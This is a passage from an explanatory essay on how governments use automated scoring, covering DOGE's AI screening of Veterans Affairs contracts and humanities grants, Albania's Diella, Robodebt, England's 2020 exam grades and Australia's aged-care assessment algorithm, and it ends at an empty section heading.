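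Agencies often judge a model by how closely its scores match those of human reviewers, but high agreement can mean very little. A research funder might have 100 applications and money for ten. If the model agrees with the reviewers that 80 are too weak, then picks ten of the other 20 at random, it will choose five of the reviewers' ten on average. Their decisions would then match on 90 of the 100 applications, even though half of the winners would be different. A program that refused every application would also match the reviewers on 90.

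Reviewers disagree with one another, which limits how closely even a perfect measure of quality could match their scores. If two reviewers' scores correlate at 0.36, and only because both partly reflect quality, a perfect measure of quality would correlate with either reviewer's scores at only 0.6 (the square root of 0.36). A model whose scores correlate with one reviewer's at 0.8 has probably learned some of that reviewer's personal tastes.

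Reviewers' scores are themselves a proxy for how well projects turn out. Testing whether automated scores agree with them requires only old applications and their marks. Testing whether automated scores predict how projects turn out takes years, and the funder usually has no results for the applications it refused, as with benefit claims that nobody reviewed. Funding some borderline applications by lottery would give it results across a wider range of scores. It would still have to decide what counts as success, and publications and citations are proxies too. It is not yet known whether language models predict the results of research better than reviewers do.

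Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements*, examined more than 1,300 papers on benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks for measuring what AI systems can do. These benchmarks tested agents, language models that carry out tasks with little supervision. The researchers checked whether the benchmarks used realistic public-sector tasks that form part of a larger process, and whether they reported cost and fairness as well as accuracy. No benchmark met all of the criteria. The standard is strict, and the researchers didn't consider how hard such a benchmark would be to build. A system could also work well in an office even if no public benchmark covers the job. But an agency can't assume that a model with a high benchmark score will mark its bids properly.

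### Veterans Affairs contracts

In February 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to review their contracts and grants within 30 days. The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs 170 hospitals for veterans, had about 76,000 contracts. Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer with no background in health care or government, came from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting team then run by Elon Musk, to help with the review. He finished the first version of a program to screen the contracts on his second day. ProPublica, an American investigative newsroom, obtained the code and the contracts the program had flagged, and published its findings in June 2025.

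The program ran a language model twice on each contract, first to extract details such as the contract number and total value, and then to classify the contract as "munchable" or not. Lavingia used "munchable" to mean that the VA could cancel the contract. Both times the model received only the first 10,000 characters of the document. Lavingia told ProPublica that he had to use an older model the VA already had under contract.

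The model was instructed to spare contracts that directly supported patient care and to flag services that VA staff could easily perform themselves, which made distance from the patient a proxy for waste. The instructions did not define terms such as "core medical/benefits" or explain how the VA works or which contracts the law requires.

Some of the errors were misreadings. The model valued about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, or about $37 billion in total, though some were worth as little as $35,000. It had sometimes picked an irrelevant number from the page or read an outdated version of the contract. The correct values were in public databases, so this step didn't need a language model.

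The model flagged several contracts for office internet service because they were multiple steps removed from patient care. That description was correct, but a hospital can't work without an internet connection. A newer, more accurate model given the same instruction could have flagged the same contracts.

In another case, the model filled in every field as "not found" and still flagged the contract, on the assumption that it covered some kind of administrative support. The contract was for maintaining ceiling lifts, which staff use to move patients safely. The program should have had a third answer, "not enough information", that would send the contract to a person.

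The program also flagged more than 500 contracts for services that the instructions listed as easy for VA staff to take over. Whether staff could take over the work depended on how many the VA would have. The VA had a hiring freeze at the time, and officials aimed to cut about 80,000 jobs. Lavingia accepted that some of the work might be better left with contractors.

ProPublica found that every clarification in the instructions that was based on past errors addressed a failure to flag a contract. Lavingia thought one of these clarifications was probably added after a DOGE colleague complained that the program wasn't aggressive enough. If a team corrects only missed contracts, each revision will tend to lengthen the list of flagged contracts, whether or not the additions are wasteful.

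The program flagged more than 2,000 contracts. ProPublica confirmed that the VA had cancelled at least two dozen of them, about 1 percent, but the VA hadn't disclosed all its cancellations. One of the cancelled contracts paid for maintenance of a gene-sequencing device used in cancer research. The department said it had ended nearly 600 contracts in total. Democratic members of the Senate's veterans committee later counted 655, according to ProPublica, and two senators complained that a list from the department was "riddled with errors and inaccuracies". The overlap between flagged and cancelled contracts doesn't prove that the program caused any cancellation.

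The department defended the review as a "commonsense precedent". Its press secretary, Pete Kasperowicz, said VA contracting experts and senior staff reviewed each decision several times, and the VA wouldn't cancel services to veterans without a contingency plan. Lavingia also said people reviewed every contract before cancelling it, and staff corrected wrong values. It is unclear how careful these reviews were. VA employees told ProPublica that earlier in the year, before Lavingia arrived, they sometimes had only hours to defend a contract. One email limited the justification to 255 characters.

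ProPublica showed the code to half a dozen experts in AI and procurement, all of whom found it flawed. Their examples show what kinds of error occurred, but not how often. To estimate an error rate, the VA could have asked contract specialists to judge a random sample of flagged and unflagged contracts without telling them the model's answer.

### Humanities grants and ChatGPT

A second DOGE review, of grants from the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), is much better documented because the people who lost their grants sued and obtained emails, spreadsheets and sworn testimony. The NEH is a federal agency that funds research, archives and public education. Colleen McMahon, the federal judge in New York who decided the case, reconstructs the process in *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* (McMahon, 2026).

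NEH grants normally pass through expert review, staff recommendations and an advisory council before the chair decides. In early 2025, executive orders required agencies to stop funding work connected with diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), among other subjects. NEH staff rated the connection of existing grants to these subjects as high, medium, low or none. Two DOGE employees, Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, used the ratings as a starting point. Fox then used ChatGPT to find more grants to cancel among those the staff had rated as unconnected.

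For each grant, Fox gave ChatGPT the short description from the agency's spreadsheet and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" The answer had to begin with yes or no, give a reason, and stay under 120 characters. Fox didn't define DEI and testified that he wasn't sure how ChatGPT understood it. He and Cavanaugh didn't read the grant applications.

The words "at all" set a very low threshold. ChatGPT answered yes for a history of how the plastics industry influenced city building codes, and for a project to recover damaged ancient Jewish writings. It also flagged a plan to digitise books that have movable flaps because it supposedly promoted "inclusivity in digitization efforts".

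When few cases are of the kind officials want to find, a low threshold can produce a list made up mostly of mistakes. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 grants, 50 promote DEI in the sense officials intend. If the question flags all 50 and a fifth of the other 950, the list has 240 grants, of which 190 (79 percent) are mistakes. A reviewer can remove those mistakes only by reading more than the sentence that got each grant flagged.

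The Veterans Affairs program also told its model to look for DEI without defining it, but the model flagged very few contracts for that reason. Procurement experts told ProPublica that the first pages of a contract are unlikely to mention DEI, whereas descriptions of humanities projects often contain words like "culture" and "identity". The results probably differed in large part because the models received different kinds of text.

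The screening also conflicted with the NEH's legal purpose. Congress told the agency to support work that reflects the diversity of American culture, including minority and tribal communities, and to pay particular regard to traditionally underrepresented groups. Applicants therefore had a reason to mention such groups even in projects mainly about something else, and the words that had helped those projects win funding could later mark them for cancellation.

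Michael McDonald, the NEH's acting chairman, received spreadsheets with ChatGPT's reasons but didn't know where they came from. On 1 April 2025 he asked Fox to spare grants whose stated reasons showed they had no DEI component, but added that the decision was Fox's. Fox and Cavanaugh refused. When lawyers later showed McDonald examples, he agreed that several of the reasons were wrong. He also testified that he didn't consider AI a suitable tool for the job.

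ChatGPT's mistakes explain only some of the cancellations. DOGE put about 1,477 grants on its cancellation lists and spared only about 40 grants awarded during the Biden administration. Many of the cancelled grants had not been marked as DEI, and McMahon found that officials had targeted them because the Biden administration had awarded them. McDonald testified that the aim was to start again with "a clean slate". If officials intended to cancel nearly everything, a perfectly accurate classifier would have changed the reasons recorded in the spreadsheet but few of the cancellations.

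On 7 May 2026 McMahon ruled that the cancellations were unlawful because they violated the constitutional guarantees of free speech and equal protection, and because DOGE had no authority to make them. The government had argued that the cuts were a lawful way to carry out the president's orders and reduce spending, and that any viewpoint discrimination came from ChatGPT. McMahon answered that ChatGPT was the government's "chosen instrument", according to WTOP News' *Judge rules Trump administration’s cancellation of humanities grants was unconstitutional* (2026). The Miami Herald reports that she found "not a scintilla of evidence" that DOGE employees had meaningfully reviewed whether ChatGPT's reasons made sense.

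The order requires the government to withdraw the cancellation notices and bars it from cancelling the grants again on similar grounds, but doesn't require it to pay the money immediately. On the day of the ruling, it wasn't clear whether the government would appeal.

The ruling doesn't give an error rate for ChatGPT, because the legal question was why officials cancelled the grants, not whether each label was correct. McMahon suggests that ChatGPT may have inferred from the repeated question that the user wanted reasons to say yes. This is plausible, but nobody in the case tested it. A researcher could test it by giving a model the same descriptions with several versions of the question, including one that asks why a project is unrelated to DEI, and counting how many labels change.

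### The case for automation, and Albania's Diella

The officials were in a hurry, the instructions were vague and the models processed very little text, so neither review fairly shows what automated scoring could do at its best. An agency with clear criteria and more time could expect better results.

The most obvious benefit of automated scoring is speed. If a specialist needed an hour for each of the VA's 76,000 contracts, the review would take 475 people working full-time for a month. A program could sort the contracts in far less time, so staff could start with the ones most likely to be wasteful. Consistency is another benefit, and an agency can repeat the scoring later if a bidder complains.

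Automation can also leave less room for favouritism. In the tender between A and B, an evaluator with a friend at B could change the winner by adding 2 quality points, and it would be hard to prove that the marks were dishonest. If a program scored the bids without any information about who had submitted them, such a friendship wouldn't affect its marks.

In September 2025 Albania's government gave the title of minister to Diella, a chatbot that had until then helped citizens use an online portal for public services. Reporter.gr's *Ράμα* reports that the prime minister, Edi Rama, said Diella would award all public tenders and make them completely free of corruption.

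Almost a year later, it was still unclear what Diella did in public tenders. El País' *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción*, citing an investigation by the Balkan Investigative Reporting Network, reports that the head of Albania's procurement agency described the project as still in development. Officials had only just finished its technical specifications. Diella therefore provides no evidence yet on whether automated awards reduce corruption.

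The government has since described a more limited role for AI. The economy minister aims to bring AI into procurement by autumn of the following year, according to the Media and Information Agency's official announcement, *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike*. The agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar* reports that Rama said at the launch of a new centralised purchasing system that technology would support every stage but people would still make the decisions. Albeu's *After "Diella," "Gjoni" is created* reports that he also announced a second AI system, Gjoni, and said losing bidders could check every page of the process by hand.

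Albanian prosecutors are investigating the state agency that built and runs Diella, alleging that its officials took bribes to rig tenders worth tens of millions of euros for a criminal group. El País reports no sign that anyone used Diella to do this, but an automated marker would not replace the accused officials. An official who can no longer change the marks may still write the specification, choose the weights or hire the company that builds the program. If he adds a requirement that only one supplier can meet, the program will apply it equally to every bid, and that supplier will win.

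## Official inquiries into three automated systems

Like the lawsuit over the humanities grants, an official inquiry can establish who decided what, and when. A royal commission or an ombudsman can obtain internal documents and question officials under oath. That may be the only way to learn that officials knew of a flaw before a system started, since a statistical study of the system's results couldn't show what they knew.

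Inquiries rarely produce an error rate. Many of their cases come from people who complained, who differ from those who gave up or never noticed a mistake. Independent specialists could check a random sample, but this would take time, and sometimes there is no right answer, as with exams that nobody sat. Inquiries also depend on honest replies from the agency, which a watchdog in Australia did not receive in 2017.

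### Robodebt and averaged income

Robodebt is the popular name for a scheme in which Australia's Department of Human Services looked for people who had received too much benefit. Claimants had told the department what they earned each fortnight, while the tax office held a figure for the whole year. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), a report on six people connected with the scheme, sets out how the program compared the two:

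1. It took a claimant's income from employment for the year from tax records.
2. It spread that income equally over the fortnights of the year.
3. For each fortnight on benefit, it compared this average with what the claimant had reported.
4. Where the average was higher, the department inferred that the claimant had under-reported, and invited evidence to the contrary.
5. If the claimant couldn't show otherwise, the department demanded part of the benefit back.

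Suppose someone earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses the job and spends the other 13 on benefit, correctly reporting no income. The year's earnings are A$26,000, so averaging assigns A$1,000 to every fortnight, including those without work. In this invented example, claimants may earn A$100 a fortnight freely and then lose 50 cents of benefit for each further dollar. The program concludes that the claimant was overpaid by

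$$13 \times 0.5 \times (1{,}000 - 100) = 5{,}850$$

The claimant owes nothing, but the department asks for A$5,850. Both inputs to the calculation, the annual income and the fortnightly reports, are correct.

Averaging works well for people with steady pay, but people often claim unemployment benefit because their pay has stopped, so the department was using the method on the people it suited least. This is close to the extremal variant of Goodhart's law, in which officials apply a proxy to cases unlike those where it works. According to the anti-corruption commission, the program looked for fortnights in which the average exceeded the reported amount. This test could make an honest claimant with uneven pay appear to owe money, but it wouldn't reveal that the department owed money to a claimant.

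In the last step, claimants had to disprove the inference. The scheme began in 2015 and went back to the 2010–11 tax year, so some people needed payslips from jobs they had left four or more years earlier. Anyone who couldn't produce them was treated as owing the debt, much as American taxpayers can lose a credit if they don't answer a letter.

The scheme was also a savings measure in the 2015–16 budget, which gave the department a savings target. This was a poor proxy for the intended outcome, which was to recover money that claimants owed. Money collected on false debts counted towards the savings as much as money collected on real ones, and every correction reduced the savings. A manager who looked only at the savings would have had little reason to doubt the method.

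Advice from 2014, before the scheme started, was that income averaging might not be consistent with social security law. The Department of Social Services, which was responsible for the policy, had also told Human Services that the proposed use of averaging was unlawful. On 25 March 2015 a cabinet committee approved the proposal, one of 51 from the social services portfolio. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, found in 2023 that the paper before the committee did not mention averaging or the legal obstacle.

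By the end of 2016 the scheme faced public criticism, and in January 2017 the department paused it to make improvements. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, the federal official who investigates complaints about government agencies, began his own investigation. In April he concluded that the scheme was operating consistently with law and policy, and it resumed. In September 2019 the Solicitor-General advised the government that aspects of averaging did not comply with the law, and the scheme ended shortly afterwards. The government later cancelled all debts based wholly or partly on averaging and promised to repay what it had collected.

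The Ombudsman made his mistake in 2017 because his office was misinformed about the 2014 advice. According to the Royal Commission, Serena Wilson, a senior official at Social Services, met his staff on 16 January 2017 and didn't tell them about the advice. His office later received it in a document that combined it with a newer, favourable advice, along with an explanation that the 2014 advice concerned a different proposal. The Royal Commission found that this explanation was false. It was hard to check because his office didn't get the instructions on which the lawyer had based the 2014 advice.

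The National Anti-Corruption Commission drew on evidence from more than 40 witnesses to investigate six people whom the Royal Commission had referred to it. It concluded that Wilson had engaged in serious corrupt conduct by intentionally misleading the Ombudsman, and that Mark Withnell, a general manager at Human Services, had done so by intentionally misleading Social Services officials in 2015 while they prepared the cabinet paper. It found no corrupt conduct by the other four. The commission made these findings on the balance of probabilities, a lower standard of proof than in a criminal trial. It didn't refer Wilson or Withnell to prosecutors because some key admissions can't be used as evidence in court.

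According to papers released by the Commonwealth Ombudsman, the Royal Commission also recommended that department heads be legally required to use their best endeavours to help the Ombudsman. The anti-corruption commission says the government has since carried out the Royal Commission's recommendations on budget proposals and on replies to the Ombudsman.

This is strong evidence about who knew what, but weaker evidence about how many debts were false. The Royal Commission found that averaging "frequently" produced inaccurate results, but to measure the error rate, somebody would have had to recalculate a random sample of debts from payslips. Even that would have been difficult, because records of which debts used averaging were incomplete. The legal conclusion did not depend on this rate, since the method itself broke the rules for calculating income.

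### England's exam grades in 2020

The government stated its aim for England's 2020 exam grades at the start, so concealment wasn't the main problem. The Covid-19 pandemic closed schools in March, so pupils couldn't sit their A-levels, the exams at 18 that decide many university places. Gavin Williamson, the education secretary, directed the exams regulator, Ofqual, to oversee a system of calculated grades. He wanted the national grade distribution to stay close to that of earlier years, as far as possible.

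He had a sensible reason. Universities and employers compare people who took their exams in different years, and teachers' estimates were, overall, well above what pupils normally achieved. But the intended outcome was for each pupil to get the grade he or she would have earned in the exam, which nobody could observe. Anyone could check the national distribution, but a computer could match it perfectly by assigning last year's grades to pupils at random. A match is therefore almost no evidence that each pupil got the right grade.

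Ofqual didn't hand grades out at random, of course. Schools sent in two things for each subject: the grade that the teachers expected each pupil to get, and a ranking of the pupils from strongest to weakest. For larger groups, the program ignored the teachers' grades. It started with the school's own results in recent years and adjusted them for this year's pupils. In simplified notation, the share of pupils at a school who would get a particular grade was

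$$P = C + r\,(q - p)$$

$C$ is the share of the school's earlier pupils who got that grade. $q$ is a prediction of how many of this year's pupils will get it, based on national data and their previous exam results, and $p$ is the same prediction for the earlier pupils. $r$ is the proportion of this year's pupils with previous results on record.

For example, suppose 5 percent of a college's earlier maths pupils got an A*, the top grade. Previous results predict that 9 percent of this year's pupils will get one, compared with 5 percent of the earlier pupils, and three-quarters of this year's pupils have previous results. The formula adds three-quarters of the 4-point difference to the earlier 5 percent, which gives the college 8 percent A*s, or about three in a class of 40. The top three pupils in the teachers' ranking get an A*, and the fourth gets an A however good her work is. If the formula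 sets the share of fails at 5 percent, the two lowest-ranked pupils fail even if the whole class has done enough to pass.

A school's past results are a fair guide to the results of a large group, but a much poorer guide to those of a particular pupil. The system did most harm to pupils who were unlike their predecessors, such as an outstanding pupil at a school that had never had an A*. Her previous results might slightly raise the school's share of top grades, but that adjustment applied to the group rather than to her.

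Schools' past results were also too limited to be a reliable guide for small classes, so the program gave weight to the teachers' generous grades, and in very small classes it used only those grades. This was statistically reasonable, but small classes are more common in fee-paying schools, so their pupils were downgraded less.

Pupils received their A-level results on 13 August. The calculation had lowered almost 40 percent of the teachers' grades, and many pupils lost university places as a result. After four days of protests, the government let each pupil keep the higher of the teacher's grade and the calculated one.

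Without exams, nobody could count the errors in either the standardised grades or the teachers' grades, so the switch to teachers' grades doesn't prove that they were more accurate. The switch gave generous schools an advantage over cautious ones, and the number of top grades jumped. Some form of standardisation was a defensible way to reduce this inconsistency, although fixed rules make more systematic errors. Roger Taylor, then the chair of Ofqual, told MPs in September 2020 that the fundamental mistake was to believe that the public would ever accept such a system. The Office for Statistics Regulation, the watchdog for British official statistics, likewise concluded in a 2021 review that public confidence was always going to be extremely hard to win.

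His explanation is incomplete. People did object to the idea of a calculated grade, but many also objected that their grade depended on how other people at their school had done, which they could not control. Better public relations would not have answered that complaint.

### How Australia decides on care at home

Australia now uses a fixed rule to distribute money for aged care. Its Support at Home programme started in November 2025 and pays for services such as cleaning, meals and gardening for older people who want to stay at home. An assessor interviews the applicant and records the answers in a digital questionnaire, the Integrated Assessment Tool. Open Forum's *Australia's aged care algorithm comes under fire* explains that the questions cover physical, cognitive and psychosocial needs and how urgently the person needs help.

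Two algorithms then use the answers. One puts the applicant into one of eight funding levels for continuing care, and the other decides the applicant's priority in the queue. The Australian National Audit Office's *Aged care single assessment system* describes the funding algorithm as rules-based. The public couldn't read the rules for most of the system's first year.

The programme's stated objective, according to the Inspector-General of Aged Care's *Inquiry into the Support at Home Program* (2026), is to help people keep living independently and maintain their physical and mental abilities. The funding level is a proxy for the support they need to do this. Its accuracy depends on the assessor's questions, the applicant's answers, the rules that combine them, and the amount of money attached to each level.

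The assessment's questions have the strongest support. Aged Care Insite, a trade publication, reports that the assessment contains 11 tools that researchers have validated, for instance by comparing their results with other measures. It warns that each tool has an error rate and that these errors compound when the algorithm combines the tools. Whether they compound depends on how the algorithm combines the scores. If it adds up 11 scores with independent errors of equal size, the errors partly cancel, and the total error is only about 3.3 times the error in one score, on a scale 11 times as long. But if someone reaches the right funding level only when all 11 tools classify them correctly, and each tool is independently right 95 percent of the time, the result is right only 57 percent of the time.

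Using validated questions also doesn't show that the resulting budget is right. A memory test may measure memory well, but somebody still has to decide how many hours of help a person with a given score should get. Aged Care Insite reports that there are no studies of how well the integrated assessments predict which services people use or what happens to them. It adds that the algorithm may systematically allocate less than experts would, underestimating needs such as safety or complex care. The missing studies could confirm or refute this suspicion.

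Like the threshold in the school-grant formula, the boundaries between funding levels can magnify small mistakes. An applicant could be placed a whole level too low because he managed the stairs that morning and told the assessor that he can climb them. Increasing funding gradually with assessed need would reduce this effect, but providers might find it harder to plan care packages with a continuous range of budgets.

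### An assessor who can't change the result

SocialMag's *Aide à domicile* (2026) explains that the regulations don't let assessors *override* the automated system, which means replacing its result with a human decision. This applies to decisions on eligibility, funding and priority, even if the assessors consider the result clinically inappropriate. They still help to plan a person's care and approve certain services, but only within the limits of the result.

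Earlier arrangements included an override. Aged Care Guide, a directory and news site for families, reports that the department removed the override without consulting providers or consumer groups, citing evidence from Senate Estimates, the hearings where senators question officials about spending. Peter Willcocks, a member of the government's aged care advisory panel, has compared the system to Robodebt for this reason.

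The comparison between Robodebt and the aged-care algorithm is partly right. In both cases, the department used a program to turn limited information into an amount of money, and a person who disagreed had to find a way around it. But Robodebt broke the law on how to calculate income, while the aged-care rules make the algorithm's result binding. A payslip could also disprove a false Robodebt claim, but no such document shows how much help an old man needs in the shower, so an error in his funding is much harder to prove.

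SocialMag retells one family's complaint to the Ombudsman, which concerns the queue rather than the budget. Their mother has a progressive neurological disease and considerable needs, but her priority meant a wait of ten to eleven months. Even if her answers were correct when she gave them, they would probably have understated her needs by the time help arrived. An assessor could foresee this from the diagnosis but couldn't move her up the queue because of it. As SocialMag warns, a single complaint can't show how well the system performs.

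Removing the override does have advantages. With an override, two people with the same needs might get different budgets because one had a lenient assessor or a persuasive relative. When total funding is fixed, extra money for one applicant may also mean a longer wait for another. A rule with no exceptions protects applicants who don't know how to argue their case, provided that the budgets it sets for them aren't systematically wrong.

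It may also lead assessors to use discretion covertly. An assessor who expects a low result can still overstate the applicant's needs, leaving a false description of the applicant on file as well as a doubtful budget. An open override would at least put a reason on record. If hundreds of assessors gave the same reason, the department would learn which need the rule had missed.

### The Ombudsman's report and the department's defence

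The Ombudsman's investigation initially covered complaints about the assessment system but not the tool itself, according to HelloCare's *Ombudsman investigating complaints about aged care tool* (April 2026). Critics found this distinction absurd. The Australian Human Rights Commission's *Commissioners welcome Ombudsman probe of automated aged care assessments* (2026) called for human oversight, transparency and a proper route to review.

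The report came out on 26 October 2026. In it, the Ombudsman, Iain Anderson, concluded that the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing had administered the system unreasonably, according to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026). Public information didn't properly explain how an applicant's answers led to a result, and Anderson said the tool would be a "technological black box" unless the department became more open. He wrote that a reasonable person would "lack confidence that the system is in fact fair and consistent", as quoted in Orange City Life, a local magazine. He also doubted that the department understood the legal framework it had created.

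He also found that the department didn't make sure that the organisations it pays to assess applicants met the quality checks in their contracts, or that every assessor had the required clinical qualifications, according to UA.News' *Australian ombudsman calls elderly care assessment algorithm unfair*, which summarises a report in *The Guardian*. Because the algorithm applies a fixed rule to what assessors record, two people with identical needs will get different funding if their assessors record the same condition differently.

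Two of the failings go back to Robodebt. The Royal Commission had recommended that agencies using automated decisions offer a way to seek review, explain themselves in plain language and publish their business rules and algorithms. It had also recommended a body to monitor and audit such decisions. EconoTimes reports that, in the Ombudsman's view, the department had complied with neither. (His office has also found automated cancellations of jobseekers' payments unlawful, as Austaxpolicy's *Commonwealth Ombudsman finds cancellation of income support payments under Target Compliance Framework* notes.)

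Anderson's report gives good evidence that the department ran the system badly and explained it poorly. His investigation didn't test whether the algorithm's results were clinically correct or establish how often people got the wrong result, although Orange City Life reports his concern that many results were inappropriate. An applicant therefore can't use the report to estimate how likely it is that her own funding is too low.

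The department defends the tool by saying that aged care funds are limited and that a standard method allocates them consistently and equitably. It also points to 22,000 live trials of the tool's questions in 2023 and to more than 200,000 assessments in 2024–25, which it used to change the funding algorithm. Yet Aged Care Guide reports evidence from Senate Estimates that the department never trialled the algorithm before the rollout. Both can be true, because testing the questions thoroughly does not test the rules that turn the answers into a binding decision. The Ombudsman said that the trials and consultations had involved earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation.

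Two hundred thousand assessments are enough to calculate very precisely how many people a given rule would put at each funding level and what that would cost. Even with that many, someone would have to follow people up afterwards or judge their needs independently to find out whether those at each level get enough help.

The department could learn more from a much smaller study. It could draw 1,000 assessments at random and ask two experienced clinicians to set a funding level for each applicant independently, without seeing the algorithm's answer. If the algorithm gave less than both clinicians in 10 percent of cases, the true rate would probably be between about 8 and 12 percent. The clinicians' disagreements with each other would show how much consistency the country had gained by removing their judgment. Their opinions are still a proxy. Tracking applicants' falls, hospital stays and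 moves into care homes would come closer to measuring the programme's purpose, but would take longer.

On 6 October, shortly before the Ombudsman reported, the department published information about the funding algorithm. He welcomed this but said it wasn't yet clear whether outside experts could use it to reproduce real results. If so, they could catch programming mistakes, find the boundaries where one answer makes a large difference, and work out which needs hardly affect the result. They would still need evidence about applicants' lives to decide whether the boundaries are in the right places.

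### Requests for review

Review figures seem to be the closest thing to an error rate. Aged Care Guide reports that reviewers upheld 92 results and changed or set aside 132. People withdrew 215 requests, and 102 requests had no legal standing.

| Way of counting | Share changed or set aside |
|---|---|
| Only the 224 requests that ended in a decision to uphold or change the result | 59% |
| All 541 requests listed | 24% |
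| 200,000 assessments, roughly the number completed in 2024–25 | 0.07% |

None of these percentages measures the system's error rate. People who ask for a review probably have stronger cases than average, so 59 percent is likely too high an estimate for everyone assessed. The last figure counts everyone who didn't ask as correctly assessed, although some may have been too ill or tired to object, or may not have known that they could. People may also withdraw a request because they have obtained a new assessment, accept the result, or have given up.

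A review may change a result because the assessor recorded an answer wrongly, in which case the rule itself may have worked as its designers intended. If the facts are right but the rule leaves out a need, a review that applies the same rule again can't fix the omission. A low number of successful reviews could therefore mean that the rule is good or that nobody has the power to correct it.

The Inspector-General of Aged Care, an independent official who monitors the aged-care system, says that relying on complaints puts the burden on older people and is hardest for those who lack confidence, support or the ability to deal with officials. If people with the greatest needs complain least, the department will get the least warning about the most harmful mistakes. According to SocialMag, the Ombudsman found that the department made too little use even of the complaints it did receive.

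### Whether to restore the override

The Ombudsman made ten recommendations. He wants the law to allow the officials responsible for an assessment to substitute their own decision when the automated one is clinically inappropriate or not in the person's best interests. The department "noted" this and pointed to a narrower process for complex cases. The government also announced a review route for exceptional circumstances, which it expects to open in January 2027. It announced an independent review of both algorithms as well, due to report in the first half of that year.

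Anne Ruston, the opposition's spokeswoman on health and aged care, has introduced a bill that goes further. It would let assessors change a result they judge inaccurate. It would also require the letters people receive to explain how the tool was used, and give everyone assessed since November 2025 the right to ask for a new assessment (HelloCare, 2026).

The government's plan makes most sense if serious errors are rare, because a small team could then examine them without disturbing the rest of the system. If the rule underestimates a common condition, though, thousands of ordinary cases will qualify as exceptional, and either the team will develop its own queue or many people will stay at the wrong level. Assessors with an override could act at once, but they would be correcting the same fault thousands of times, perhaps in different ways. The best remedy for that kind of error is to change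 the rule. Nobody has published evidence showing whether serious errors in Australia are rare or common.

The Senate Community Affairs References Committee agreed with the Ombudsman in November. Its inquiry had begun a year earlier with nine terms of reference, listed in *Support at Home Program* (2025). They include prices, co-payments and financial hardship, but don't mention the assessment tool. The committee was due to report on 24 November 2026, but it published interim findings instead and extended the inquiry by a year.

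The Senate inquiry's interim report makes 19 recommendations, according to HeadTopics' *Senate Report Calls for Human Override of Support at Home Algorithms*, a summary of an ABC News story. One is to change the law immediately so that people can intervene at the point of assessment. Senators argued that the algorithms frequently underestimate need and so create artificial scarcity. They based their judgment of how often this happens on testimony, including from many people with direct experience of the system. Labor senators, who belong to the governing party, declined to comment on the recommendations until the final report.

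The inquiry also raised a problem for the argument based on limited funds. HeadTopics reports that the government spent A$1.4 billion less than planned in the last financial year. On 30 June, more than 106,000 people were still waiting for the level of help that officials had approved. Rebekha Sharkie, a Centre Alliance MP, said, citing industry figures, that providers could have served another 30,000 people. Sam Rae, the aged-care minister, replied that providers had been slower than expected to meet demand, and that the government had doubled the aged-care budget to A$44 billion since 2022.

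If Rae is right, providers lacked the staff to deliver much more care that year, even with higher funding levels. If Sharkie is right, money was available but something other than staffing held it back. Either way, the underspending weakens the claim that a strict rule was the only way to stay within the budget, but it doesn't show that the algorithm assessed anyone wrongly.

According to the same summary, more than 6,400 people had died while waiting for their funding. Some deaths are inevitable in a queue of very old and ill people, so the number doesn't measure how many deaths earlier help would have prevented. But the priority algorithm deserves as much scrutiny as the one that sets the budget, because people who die waiting get no benefit from a package, however generous it is.

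In her submission to the committee, the Inspector-General accepts that the tool's purpose is consistency, but argues that, along with co-payments and administrative hurdles, it also works as a means of rationing care and limiting federal spending. She says people then decline while they wait, and end up in hospital or a care home sooner than they needed to. Much of this is based on what people have told her office rather than on a measured effect, and she complains that key information about the programme is unavailable or hard to get.

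If she is right, even the savings are doubtful. Suppose a lower funding level saves A$10,000 a year per person on home care, but one in ten people who receive it enters a care home a year early, at an extra cost of A$120,000. The average extra cost is A$12,000 per person, so the government loses money, but a department that judged the tool only by home-care spending would see a saving.

### Budgets for disability support

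Australia's National Disability Insurance Scheme, which pays for support for disabled people, also plans to use computer-guided tools, according to Healthed's *First Robodebt, now NDIS & aged care*. The tools would generate a budget after somebody has assessed a participant's needs. Critics call this "robo-planning".

Much as in home care, a person collects the information and a program uses it to set a budget. Disability adds some difficulties, because a working-age participant may need support for study, a job or raising children, and two people with the same impairment can want very different lives. A budget tool could still be fairer than planners whose decisions vary from office to office. The agency can test this before the results become binding by running the tool alongside its planners on the same cases and having independent assessors judge the cases where the two budgets differ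 most.

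## Experiments on how officials use scores and confidence displays

Running a budget tool alongside human planners shows how often the two disagree, but not what planners do once they see the tool's answer. They may follow it, ignore it or change what they are trying to achieve. Some systems also display a confidence level, which is meant to help officials decide when to step in.

### What a displayed confidence refers to

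Imagine a home-care system that shows an assessor "92% likely to belong in band 3". The band is a category in the agency's records with a fixed budget attached, so the percentage is a claim about the record. It is well calibrated if 92 percent of the people who get this display end up recorded in band 3:

$$P(B = 3 \mid c = 0.92) = 0.92$$

Here $B$ is the recorded band and $c$ is the displayed confidence. The formula does not include the person's needs. If 1,000 people get this display, about 920 will be recorded in band 3. If the band's budget meets the needs of 90 percent of those 920, 828 people get the help they need. If it meets the needs of only half, 460 do. The display is perfectly calibrated in both cases. A better model might raise the displayed confidence from 92 to 99 percent, but the assessor would know no more about whether the budget is enough.

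The confidence display can also lead officials to check the wrong files. An agency with few staff might have them check only the cases where the software is unsure, which mostly belong to people near the boundary between two bands or people with unusual records. A man whose file looks typical but who has a need that the bands leave out will get a high confidence score, and nobody will review his file. If 8,000 of 10,000 cases are high-confidence, and 5 percent of people in both the high-confidence group and the rest have such a need, nobody will review the files of 400 of the 500 people affected.

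A percentage in a large language model's answer may just be generated text, like the rest of the answer. The agency would have to check such figures against past cases before treating them as probabilities of the recorded category, let alone of the intended outcome.

### Deference, distrust and selective adherence

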